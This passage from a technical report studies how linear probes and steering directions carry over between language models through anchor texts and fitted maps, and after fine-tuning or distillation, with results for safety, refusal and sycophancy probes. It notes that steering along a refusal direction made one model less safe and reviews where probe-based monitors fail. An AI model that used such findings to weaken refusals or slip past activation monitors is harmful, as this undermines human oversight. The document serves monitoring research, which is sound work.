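A second model has the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that (u, v) becomes (−v, u). The cosine between x, now (−4, 3), and the first anchor, now (0, 1), is still 3/5. A third model stretches the first axis of the original by a factor of three, which turns x into (9, 4), y into (3, 3) and the anchors into (3, 0), (0, 1) and (−3, −1).

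| Model | Anchor coordinates of x | Anchor coordinates of y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.80, −0.99 | 0.32, 0.95, −0.89 |
| Rotated | 0.60, 0.80, −0.99 | 0.32, 0.95, −0.89 |
| Stretched | 0.91, 0.41, −1.00 | 0.71, 0.71, −0.89 |

A probe that adds the first two coordinates scores x at about 1.4 and y at about 1.3 in the original and rotated models. In the stretched model, it scores x at about 1.3 and y at about 1.4, so the ranking reverses.

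Unlike a Procrustes map, an unpenalised regression would have handled the stretch perfectly, because three points not on a line determine an affine map of the plane. Anchor coordinates therefore depend on much the same assumption as Procrustes maps, that the two models differ by little more than a rotation.

A constant shift in the activations also distorts the cosines. If a model adds (10, 10) to every activation, all the points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and the cosines of x with all three anchors exceed 0.99. Subtracting the anchors' average activation from every activation before computing the cosines removes the shift.

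### One layer or all of them

Bakker and Louizos applied the method to probes for language models. Their single-layer version takes the activation at one layer and measures its angle to each anchor's activation at that layer:

angular distance = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

The angle between two vectors is the arccosine of their cosine similarity, in radians. On XSTest, single-layer probes tested within single models did slightly better with angles than with cosines (AUROC 93.8 against 92.3 for Qwen2.5-3B, and 97.5 against 97.1 for Qwen2.5-7B).

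The single-layer version still requires someone to decide which layers correspond. The all-layer version, which Bakker and Louizos call global, avoids that choice:

1. Run the text through the model and join the residual-stream vectors from all layers end to end. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
2. Do the same for each anchor. There are 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics, and 600 for safety.
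3. Compute the angular distance from the text's long vector to each anchor's.
4. Standardise each of the 300 or 600 distances with the mean and standard deviation from the source model's training texts.
5. Train a logistic regression on the result.

For the target network, steps 1 to 3 use its own activations, and everything else comes from the source network. In the safety task, where the probe judges a whole reply, the method computes the distances for each token and then averages them.

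The long vectors can have different numbers of dimensions in different models, because each angle is between two vectors from the same model. If each layer of the target were a rotated copy of the matching source layer, every angle would be the same in both models, even with a different rotation at each layer. The angles are not guaranteed to match if the models have different depths.

Layers with large activations dominate the comparison, because the dot product of two long vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer. Bakker and Louizos join the layers without rescaling them, and residual streams usually grow with depth, so the later layers probably have the most influence on the angle. Their formula also omits the centring that would protect against shifts.

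Within a single model, reducing 131,072 numbers to a few hundred angles hurts probe performance surprisingly little. On the safety task, anchored probes scored 94.9 on BeaverTails and 87.5 on Toxic-chat, against 96.5 and 88.6 for ordinary probes. Anchored probes did better than ordinary ones, at 81.8 against 77.9, when predicting from the first 128 tokens of a mathematical solution whether it would be correct. This report covers their scores on other models, and how they compare with Procrustes maps, alongside the other held-out tests.

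Step 4 can go wrong because the target's distances may have a different mean and spread from the source's. For a linear probe, a wrong mean only adds a constant to all scores, which does not affect the AUROC. If a small neural network replaces the linear probe, a wrong mean can change the AUROC. In the safety task, such networks averaged 57.7 and 62.9 on other models when Bakker and Louizos kept the source's statistics. Standardising with the target's own anchors, which needs no labels, raised these averages to 76.5 and 78.0.

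### Carrying a direction through anchor space

A probe on anchor coordinates is closely related to an ordinary direction. Suppose the coordinates are cosines and the probe gives anchor i the weight cᵢ. Write âᵢ for the anchor's activation scaled to length one. The score of an activation h is then

Σ cᵢ (âᵢ · h) / ‖h‖ = (Σ cᵢ âᵢ) · h / ‖h‖

The probe scores h along the direction Σ cᵢ âᵢ, a weighted sum of anchor activations. Applying the same weights to the target model's anchor activations gives a direction in the target's own space. That direction can also be used for steering, which needs a vector in that space.

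*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) uses such recipes to transfer directions between five models from different families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. The 300 anchors are prompts from HELM, a collection of benchmarks, with 20 from each of 15 datasets. For each model, Kim and Han take every anchor's last-token activation at one layer, subtract the mean over the anchors, and scale the result to length one. The resulting vectors form the 300 rows of a matrix Â.

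They studied ten "behavioural axes", such as refusal, sentiment and sycophancy, each defined by 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. A direction passes from the source models to the target in four steps:

1. In each source model, compute the mean difference v and scale it to length one.
2. Project it into anchor space as Âv, which lists its cosines with the 300 anchors. The mean needs no subtracting here, because v is already a difference.
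3. Average these lists over the source models to get one list c.
4. In the target model, build the direction Âᵀc, using the target's own anchor matrix.

Only the source models need labelled prompts. However, the last step is not an exact inverse of the second. In the three-anchor example, the direction (1, 0) has the anchor coordinates (1, 0, −0.71). Multiplying each scaled anchor by its coordinate and adding the results gives (1.5, 0.5), which is 18 degrees off, even though source and target are the same model. The rebuilt direction is biased towards the directions in which the anchors vary most. In *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, Maiorca and Moschella instead invert the relative representation, using anchor space as an intermediate space between two models. Inversion would recover (1, 0) exactly in the example, but in a real model it would also magnify noise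 along directions in which the anchors barely vary.

### Four families that agree and one that does not

Kim and Han first compared the projected directions. For the same axis, directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with one another in anchor space. The average between Gemma and these four was 0.19.

They then tested detection on each of the five models in turn, training logistic regressions on anchor coordinates from the other four and applying them to new prompts in the held-out model. One classifier per axis separated positive from negative prompts, and another identified which of the ten axes a positive prompt belonged to. When the held-out model was from one of the four agreeing families, the AUROC averaged 0.95 and the ten-way accuracy averaged 0.83. For Gemma they were 0.74 and 0.16, compared with 0.50 and 0.10 for guessing.

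| Axis | Cosine among the four | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC, four as targets | AUROC, Gemma as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Science | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Factual | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
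| Emotion | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Gender bias | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Race bias | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

These scores probably overstate how well the behaviours transfer, because the positive and negative prompts for four of the axes come from different datasets. The "toxicity" classifier, for example, separates toxic online comments from news articles, which it could do by style alone. Three of the four perfect scores are on these axes. When both classes come from one dataset, the scores range from 0.77 for emotion (anger against joy) to 1.00 for sycophancy.

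The ten-way test has the same weakness, because recognising the dataset is usually enough to identify the axis. Gender and race bias are the exceptions because they share a dataset, and the classifier did not reliably distinguish them. With Mistral as the target, it recognised every gender-bias prompt but only 1 per cent of the race-bias prompts. Kim and Han interpret this as evidence of a shared region for bias, but a shared dataset would produce the same result.

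A better test is to apply the refusal classifier to datasets it was not trained on. Across the four families, its AUROC was 0.96 on XSTest and 0.81 on JailbreakBench, whose harmless prompts include some borderline cases. On Gemma, the figures were 0.78 and 0.68. Some of the anchors came from XSTest, though no test prompt was itself an anchor. There are no native detection probes for comparison, so it is unknown how much of a native probe's performance the transferred classifier retains.

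Kim and Han also picked each model's layer to maximise the agreement between families, which requires labelled directions from the target that would not be available in practice. This selection seems to have made no difference, since using a layer five-eighths of the way through every model gave an average AUROC of 0.91 over all five targets, against 0.90 with the chosen layers.

Transfer required few anchors and sources. With Mistral as the target, ten-way accuracy was 0.83 with 75 anchors and 0.84 with 600. Accuracy was 0.80 with either Llama or Qwen as the only source and 0.84 with all four sources, so averaging helped only a little. With Gemma as the only source, accuracy fell to 0.47, but AUROC on the separate axes was still 0.92.

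Judging by that last pair of numbers, Gemma seems to differ in where its activations lie as well as in which way its directions point. When Gemma was the target, the ten-way classifier found 1 per cent of the mathematics prompts, although the AUROC for mathematics was 0.97. A shift that affects all prompts equally can change a ten-way choice but leaves AUROC unchanged. Cosines between directions were also a poor guide to detection. Gemma's "factual" direction pointed slightly away from the others, but the transferred classifier still reached 0.83.

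The smaller Gemma-2-2B shares Gemma's behaviour, and Kim and Han do not test any explanation for it. Uneven stretching is a plausible cause, since anchor coordinates can't correct for it and Sadeghi and Becker's regressions suggested something similar in Gemma-3-12B. If so, the problem does not affect every task, because Bakker and Louizos's all-layer probes worked well on Gemma-3-12B for trivia questions.

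### Steering with rebuilt directions

To test steering, Kim and Han rebuilt the directions in Mistral-7B from the other four models and added them to the residual stream at strengths from −5 to +5. They compared the rebuilt directions with Mistral's own mean-difference directions and a random vector. The table gives the change in each measure between strengths −5 and +5.

| Measure | Rebuilt | Native | Random |
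|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal rate, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Refusal rate, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |
| Gender-bias rate | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Race-bias rate | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mathematics accuracy | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

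For refusal, sentiment and emotion, the rebuilt directions had between 45 and 98 per cent of the native effect, while the random vector had little effect. This is good evidence that the recipes transfer something causal to Mistral, but Mistral is only one target and belongs to the agreeing cluster.

On WildJailbreak, the refusal rate was 0.81 without steering, 0.86 at +5 and 0.64 at −5, so most of the change came from making the model less safe. The "refusal rate" is the share of replies that the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged safe, so it could include harmless nonsense. The rate rose more clearly on JailbreakBench, from 0.33 to 0.65 with the rebuilt direction and to 0.54 with the native one.

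Steering at full strength also damaged the model. Mathematics accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.15 or less at both extremes, even with the random vector. The near-zero changes in the table do not reflect this drop. Bias rates also rose at both extremes with every vector. A test at strengths that preserve mathematics accuracy would better show whether these directions are usable in practice.

### Probes as sums of a few activations

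In *Probing by Analogy*, Leask and Al Moubayed decompose a trained probe's direction into a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations while keeping its performance on the task. To rebuild the probe in another model, one would run the texts that produced those activations through that model and sum the new activations using the original weights.

The mean difference is already a weighted sum of example activations. With 100 examples per class, each positive activation has the weight 1/100 and each negative one −1/100. Recomputing this sum in the target network gives a native probe, but requires all 200 labelled texts. A recipe of ten texts and their weights is much easier to store and share, and it doesn't need the labels.

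If the target's activations are an affine function of the source's, h′ = Mh + b, the rebuilt sum is

Σ cᵢ h′(xᵢ) = M (Σ cᵢ h(xᵢ)) + (Σ cᵢ) b

When the weights sum to zero, the offset disappears and the direction w becomes Mw. The recipe therefore carries the direction through a stretch as well as a rotation, without an estimate of M. But Mw is the correct result for a steering direction, not a probe, so a probe that uses the rebuilt sum could still rank texts wrongly after an uneven stretch. Multiplying the sum in each model by the inverse covariance of that model's activations would correct this, because the stretch then cancels out of the score. Estimating the covariance requires many more than ten texts, but they don't need labels.

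Leask and Al Moubayed describe their probes as invariant to affine transformations. They use them to compare base models with fine-tuned versions, and find that simple transformations of parts of the space sometimes partly explain why a probe fails after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a much smaller change than switching to another model family. A sum of ten activations does little to average out differences, so if an unrelated model treats even one of the ten texts differently, the whole direction moves.

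### What the target has to provide

To use an anchored probe on a target model, someone needs the anchor texts, the probe's weights and the source model's scaling statistics. They run the anchors through the target once, without labels or training. They don't need the source model, whereas fitting a map requires either that model or its saved activations. Ten models require ten passes over the anchors, instead of a separate map for each of the 45 pairs.

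The extra computation happens when the probe runs. An ordinary probe on Llama-3.1-8B needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while comparing an all-layer vector with 600 anchors takes about 79 million. That is about 1 per cent of the model's own computation per token, but the monitor has to collect activations from every layer. Storing the all-layer vectors for 1,000 texts takes about 500 MB.

The method also requires the two models to arrange the anchors in similar patterns. Bakker and Louizos tested this by hiding which anchor was which. A matching algorithm received only the distances between the 600 anchors in each model and had to pair them up. It paired 20.7 per cent correctly, where random pairing would get 0.16 per cent. Models from the same family agreed much more closely than models from different families:

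| Dataset | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| Toxic-chat | 46.8% | 5.3% |

Even 5 per cent is about 30 times the chance rate, so unrelated models share some of the pattern. In normal use the identities are known, and the models only have to agree enough along the directions the probe uses. The anchors must also vary along those directions. If the anchors are all equally harmful, their coordinates may barely reflect harmfulness, so the choice of anchors can determine whether a probe transfers.

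## The same direction or a shifted counterpart: definitions and tests

A fitted map and a set of anchor texts can each produce a vector in the target model's space. Whether that vector is "the same direction" as the original depends on the definition. Researchers use the phrase, and words such as "shared" or "universal", for at least five different claims.

### Five claims of different strength

The strongest claim is exact identity, which means that the mapped direction or subspace has the same orientation as its counterpart in the target and that the two models' activations occupy the same region of it. Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *ATLAS*. They searched one language model for a subspace they had found in another, set numerical limits for both conditions, and later applied the scheme to recordings from mouse cortex.

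The orientation may match in the two networks even though the data have moved or spread out. Seneque and colleagues call this "redistribution", and it is the clearest case of a shifted counterpart.

The other three claims don't require matching geometry. A carried probe may point in a different direction from the native probe and still sort the texts the same way. A carried steering direction may change the target's behaviour as much as the target's own direction does. The weakest claim is decodability, which means only that some probe trained on the target can predict the property, and involves no source model.

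| If this holds | it follows that | but not that |
|---|---|---|
| Same orientation, same position | the old probe and threshold both work, if each class keeps its place | later layers use the structure in the same way |
| Same orientation, data shifted uniformly | the ranking survives | the old threshold works |
| Same classifications | the property is decodable | the directions are parallel |
| Same causal effect | the direction influences the target's behaviour | the direction is a good probe |
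| Decodability | a native probe works | any carried probe works |

The first two rows are safest for single directions. If a transferred probe is parallel to the native one, their scores differ only in scale and offset, and retention is exactly 100 per cent. But two models can share a plane and still separate the classes along different lines within it.

A property can be decodable in a model even when probes transferred from other models perform near chance on it. When Bakker and Louizos transferred their probes for correct maths solutions to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the AUROC was 52.4 out of 100, where 50 is chance. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 78.5. On Llama-3.2-3B, probes for the correct TruthfulQA answer trained on any of the other models performed near chance, although the model's own probe did well.

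Claims about a direction's causal effect can't be ranked in a single order with the other claims. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma-3-12B's own mean difference was a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet adding it still changed the model's behaviour. The best truthfulness probes in their three models had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect. Even an exact match between directions would not establish a causal effect. Seneque and colleagues therefore require a separate behavioural test before saying that a recovered subspace mediates behaviour, and none of their results met that standard.

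### Measuring orientation

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes representational measures, which compare internal activations, from functional measures, which compare outputs. It warns that each gives only a partial view. The usual representational measure for two directions is their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

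Comparing a cosine with that of random directions can overstate agreement. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size, which makes 0.13 look large, but activations vary mostly along a few directions, and mean differences tend to lie along those directions whatever the labels are. Sadeghi and Becker built a stricter baseline by shuffling the source's labels, recomputing the mean difference, and comparing the mapped result with the target's own mean difference. The 95th percentile of these cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 depending on the models and the concept, so a cosine of 0.5 is good evidence only in some cases. With the real labels, the cosine was between 0.53 and 0.81 and exceeded its own baseline in 10 of 12 cases.

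Principal angles generalise the cosine comparison to subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. There are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of these angles.

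For example, a floor and a ramp with a 30-degree slope meet in a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees. The mean of 15 degrees doesn't show that one direction has tilted by twice as much. Partly for this reason, Seneque and colleagues check both the mean and the largest angle.

Measures that search for the best match, such as canonical correlation analysis (the matching step in SVCCA), need a random baseline even more. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), coordinates associated with a behaviour had average top correlations between models of 0.94 and 0.97 on two kinds of measurement. The same number of random coordinates reached 0.67 and 0.82.

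It also helps to confirm that a measure detects a match when there is one. To test similarity scores that it had corrected for network size, the Brbic Lab at EPFL planted a known shared structure in the data. The corrected scores stayed high, and they fell smoothly as the noise increased.

### Measuring position and spread

Angles ignore where the data lie. Three measures compare the two clouds of activations after mapping:

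- The mean shift is the distance between the clouds' averages. Alpman and Altun use the same words for the mean difference between two classes in one model, which is a different quantity.
- The squared Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance over all ways of pairing the points of one cloud with those of the other.
- The energy distance is 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖, where X and X′ are random points from one cloud, Y and Y′ are random points from the other, and E is the average. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

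Suppose the source's activations are two points on a line, at 0 and 2.

| Target's activations | Mean shift | Squared Wasserstein | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (moved) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 and 4 (spread out) | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The mean shift is unaffected by the change in spread. The other two measures are affected by both changes but don't show which one occurred, so a study of redistribution needs all three.

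Position was the main obstacle in a multiple-choice test by Seneque and colleagues. They checked 384 cases in the target model against the region that the source's data occupied, and 110 fell inside. They rejected 268 of the other 274 because the centre was too far away, and only six because of the angle. The angles did not match well either, so the difference was not purely a shift in position.

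### Measuring use

Retention and steering effect measure what a transferred direction does, regardless of its geometry. A fair comparison of steering effects must hold side effects constant, because stronger steering increases both. Sadeghi and Becker define the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, on 200 neutral sentences. This divergence is zero if steering leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

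They steer at six strengths and interpolate to the point where every direction has the same small side effect, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats. At that point they compute

steering ratio = effect of the carried mean difference / effect of the target's own mean difference

For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the gap between the log-likelihoods of the true answer and the most likely false answer. Two directions that disturb neutral text equally may disrupt the answers to different degrees, so the comparison is fair only to the extent that neutral sentences represent the task.

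### How a cosine of 0.13 can keep 95 per cent

The link between cosine and AUROC is simple if the noise is equal in all directions. Suppose the safe and unsafe texts form two round, normally distributed clouds with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres lie 2 apart. A probe along the line between the centres gives a random unsafe text a score 2 higher than a random safe one, on average. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the unsafe text wins with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. More generally,

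AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where d′ is the distance between the class means along the probe, divided by the standard deviation within each class. Turning the probe by an angle θ leaves the noise unchanged and shrinks d′ to 2 cos θ.

| Angle | Cosine | d′ | AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.73 | 0.89 | 92% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 62% |
| 82.5° | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 17% |

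Alpman and Altun's results differ sharply from the last row. Their probes separated hard problems from easy ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The carried and native mean-difference probes had a cosine of only about 0.13. Native probes reached an AUROC of 0.787, and with equal noise a probe at that cosine would get about 0.54. The carried probes reached 0.776, or about 95 per cent retention. With only 108 test problems, an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the retention figure is imprecise, but sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.776 and 0.54.

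Unequal noise can explain it. For a probe w, class means that differ by Δ, and within-class covariance Σ,

d′ = w · Δ / √(wᵀΣw)

so performance depends on signal relative to noise, while the cosine depends only on the directions themselves. Suppose the classes differ by 8 along a noisy axis, where the standard deviation is 8, and by 1 along a quiet axis, where it is 1. Each axis alone gives d′ = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. The target's own mean difference is (8, 1), almost entirely along the noisy axis. If the carried probe is (0, 1), along the quiet axis, the cosine between them is 1/√65, or 0.12, and yet the carried probe keeps 99 per cent of the native one's above-chance AUROC. A low cosine therefore does not show that a transfer failed. Tsatsos found a related pattern after distillation, where probes kept working although the directions had rotated.

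The two probes in this example have equal AUROC, but they are not interchangeable. The noise on the two axes is independent, so the probes make different mistakes. With thresholds midway between the classes, each probe classifies about 69 per cent of the texts correctly, but they assign the same label to only 57 per cent. A probe that combined both axes properly would reach an AUROC of 0.84. Researchers usually report retention, which can't show whether a carried probe gives the same classifications as the native probe. To show that, they would have to compare the two probes' scores text by text.

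Some of the disagreement between directions is estimation error. Alpman and Altun measured this error by splitting each training set in half and fitting a probe to each half. On MATH-500, with 54 problems per half, two mean-difference probes from the same model had a cosine of about 0.78. They divided the cosine between models by the geometric mean of these within-model cosines, then corrected for the part of the probe that a map built from 600 anchors can't transfer. A result of 1 would mean that the models' directions agree apart from these two sources of error.

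| Task | Corrected agreement | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of replies (hh-rlhf) | 0.63 | 99.5% |
| XSTest | 0.51 | 98.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 85.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.21 | 94.6% |

The directions differ even on the tasks where transfer is nearly perfect, and MATH-500 has the lowest agreement but not the lowest retention. Fitting the map on 20,000 sentences instead of 600 raised the average cosine from 0.28 to 0.43, but the average AUROC rose only from 0.88 to 0.89.

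Cosine can be just as misleading for steering. Sadeghi and Becker transferred the sentiment mean differences from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. The transferred directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, no better than with shuffled labels, but they produced 72 and 70 per cent of its steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference seems to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment, so the cosine mainly reflects those. Partly adjusting the directions for the within-class covariance raised the cosine to as much as 0.50 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen.

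High retention on an easy task can also hide a substantial loss, because AUROC flattens out near 1. If the native AUROC is 0.97, a carried probe that loses a third of its d′ still has a retention of about 84 per cent. Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC, but only 65 to 79 per cent of d′.

### What a test can hold out

"Held-out" usually means that the test texts were not in the training set. A transfer experiment can hold out much more, and each choice rules out a different explanation for a good result.

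| Held out | A good result can't then come from |
|---|---|
| Examples | memorising the training texts |
| Dataset | quirks of one dataset, such as its style |
| Target labels | training or tuning on the target's labels |
| The concept, while fitting the map | a map fitted to that one distinction |
| Layer or site | picking the best of many places after seeing the results |
| Model family | choices that suit only the families used in development |

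Held-out examples can still have near-copies in the training set. TruthfulQA has several answers per question, so Alpman and Altun keep all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. Related genes cause the same problem in *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (2026), a project that passes vectors from a DNA model into language models. Removing every training gene related to a gene in the development set cut the training set from 8,319 genes to 6,291.

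A probe can perform worse on a new dataset even if the model stays the same. Bakker and Louizos's ordinary probes for correct maths solutions, for example, averaged 77.9 on MATH-500 but 63.0 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A study that changes both the model and the dataset should therefore also report the same-model result on the new dataset. Otherwise, readers may mistake a loss caused by the dataset for one caused by the transfer.

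Target labels can leak in through small choices. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps and carried weights without target labels, but they set the strength of the covariance adjustment to the value that worked best for the target's own probe. This one number probably matters little, but someone without target labels could not have chosen it that way. Bakker and Louizos avoid this problem when choosing among several source probes by testing each one on the other source models.

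Fitting the map on neutral text keeps the concept out of the fitting data. If the anchors come from the test domain instead, the map may work for reasons that don't extend to other tasks. Alpman and Altun replaced their 600 encyclopaedia-style sentences with unlabelled question-and-answer pairs in TruthfulQA's format, none of which used a test question. The AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and they attribute part of the gain to the shared template. Matching the anchors to the test format is sensible in practice, but it makes the result weaker evidence that a general map exists.

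Results can depend heavily on the layer. At 60 per cent of the models' depth, Alpman and Altun's mean-difference probes for TruthfulQA had 86 per cent retention, compared with 59 per cent halfway through the models. Choosing the layer after seeing such results would inflate the score. Even if every layer performed at chance, the best of six independent candidates would average an AUROC of about 0.57 on a test with 108 balanced examples. Seneque and colleagues chose among six candidate sites using a separate set of 64 responses, then fixed the site before the final test. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* also fixed the layer before scoring one of its language models, but the change of plan that added this model was approved only after the development results were known.

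The hardest test holds out a whole model family. Bakker and Louizos fixed their probes and their choice of source before they introduced OLMo-3, Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS as targets. The number of model pairs in such studies can overstate the sample size. Six models make 30 ordered pairs, but an oddity in one model affects ten of them. Sadeghi and Becker's 12 comparisons come from three models and two concepts, and each model appears in eight.

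### Controls

Retention is measured against the native probe, but a transferred probe can slightly outperform it. With OLMo-3-7B as the target, Alpman and Altun's transferred probes for MATH-500 had a median AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.771 for the native probe. Native probes also learn from limited data, so retention slightly above 100 per cent is not a concern.

Random directions show how well a direction performs when it carries no information. For probes, the spread of scores over many random directions matters more than their average, which will be close to 0.5. For steering, the random direction needs to have the same side effect as the real one. When Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama, Qwen and Gemma towards answering "I don't know", each model's own mean-difference direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random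 direction.

Shuffling the text pairs tests the map, which a random direction does not do. The researcher matches each source activation with the target activation of a different text and fits the map again. This keeps the average and spread of both sets of activations but removes the correspondence between texts. If the transferred direction still works, it did not depend on that correspondence. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* uses five maps refitted in this way, along with a random map and a sham run that writes only zeros into the language model. It predicts in its plan that the shuffled and random maps will stay within 2 per cent of the sham run.

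Testing a direction for an unrelated concept also helps show whether a transferred direction is specific to its own concept. If a transferred sentiment direction detected harmful requests as well as the transferred harmfulness direction did, both would probably be responding to something general, such as emotional tone. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* uses a similar control, giving each question the vector of a gene from another cluster.

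*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which studies probes for word categories within one small model, replaces each category with random tokens of similar frequency and length, using 20 random draws per category. Even if the real category outperforms all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so stronger evidence requires more draws.

The last control tests whether the task needs a model's activations at all. A classifier that uses only the text works unchanged with any model, so it requires no transfer. Alpman and Altun tried two, one based on word frequencies and one on MiniLM, a small text-embedding model. On prompt-injection examples like those in training, the text classifiers scored 0.996 and the transferred probes 0.990, so transfer gave no advantage. On harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both text classifiers scored 0.76 and the transferred probes 0.95.

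Even a feature as simple as length can produce a signal. Alpman and Altun matched the hard and easy MATH-500 problems for length to within 15 per cent, and a classifier using only length still scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

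## Reusing a probe after fine-tuning or distillation

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights, so the new model keeps the original's width and depth and starts with the same axes. If training changes the activations only moderately, a probe trained on the original model should still work on the fine-tuned one without a map or anchors. How well it works in practice depends on the property it detects and the kind of training.

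### From a base model to its distilled and chat versions

Tsatsos tested four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The developer of each base model also turned it into a chat model by instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable replies. DeepSeek turned each base model into a reasoning model by distillation, fine-tuning it on about 800,000 samples prepared with its own stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

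Distillation changes a model substantially. In a preliminary run, the average cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after distillation ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. For models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, it was at least 0.9998. Tsatsos left the reinforcement learning models out of the main experiment because a probe would almost certainly still work on models that had changed so little.

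The probes learned to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest. Tsatsos made eight groups, each combining one type of safe prompt with the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, then trained on seven and tested on the eighth, in rotation. A second test used 2,474 prompts from other sources: 1,319 benign but harmful-sounding prompts and 655 toxic ones from the OR-Bench benchmark, and 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The OR-Bench scores below measure how well the probes separate the benign prompts from the toxic ones.

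Each change in the table is from a probe's AUROC on its own base model to its AUROC on the successor. The retention figures are based on Tsatsos's AUROCs for native probes, which were also trained on XSTest.

| Successor | Rotation | Change, XSTest | Retention, XSTest | Change, OR-Bench | Retention, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 98% | −0.010 | 96% |
| Llama-8B, distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 92% | +0.042 | 99% |
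| Qwen-14B, distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 95% | +0.011 | 95% |
| Qwen-32B, distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 97% | −0.015 | 94% |
| Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | 93% | +0.016 | 112% |
| Llama-8B, chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | 95% | +0.024 | 77% |
| Qwen-14B, chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | 94% | +0.053 | 81% |
| Qwen-32B, chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | 98% | +0.011 | 95% |

No probe's score fell by more than 0.015. The two lowest retention figures belong to probes whose scores rose. The Llama and Qwen-14B chat models separate the OR-Bench prompts much better than their base models do, and the old probes captured only part of that improvement. An auditor who checks only whether the old probe got worse would miss this.

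Small losses remain possible. The XSTest confidence interval for one distilled model extends down to −0.045, and the intervals are too narrow because any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven groups. The models come from only two base families and one distillation recipe, and the chat models received text without their usual chat format.

### Why the rotation did little damage

The rotation in the table is the angle between the mean differences of the base model and its successor, after dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. The probe loses almost no performance even though this angle is 35 degrees. A two-dimensional example shows how this is possible.

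Suppose the class means differ by (2, 0) in the base model, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each axis, and the probe lies along the first axis. Fine-tuning changes the difference to (2, 1.15), a turn of 30 degrees. The probe still measures a difference of 2, so its AUROC does not change. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model could also use the second axis and reach a separation of 2.31. The old probe's separation is 87 per cent of that, which is the cosine of 30 degrees. But if the noise on the second axis had a standard deviation of 3, the new probe would gain almost nothing from that axis, and the old probe would reach 98 per cent of the new probe's separation.

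Tsatsos's results for distilled models fall between these two cases. Based on the cosine of the angle, the old probes should keep 0.82 to 0.86 of the native probes' class separation, but they kept 0.88 to 0.98. Part of the rotation is therefore probably in directions that do little to separate the prompts. The evidence is thin because it comes from four models (p = 0.035), and the chat models did not consistently exceed the prediction.

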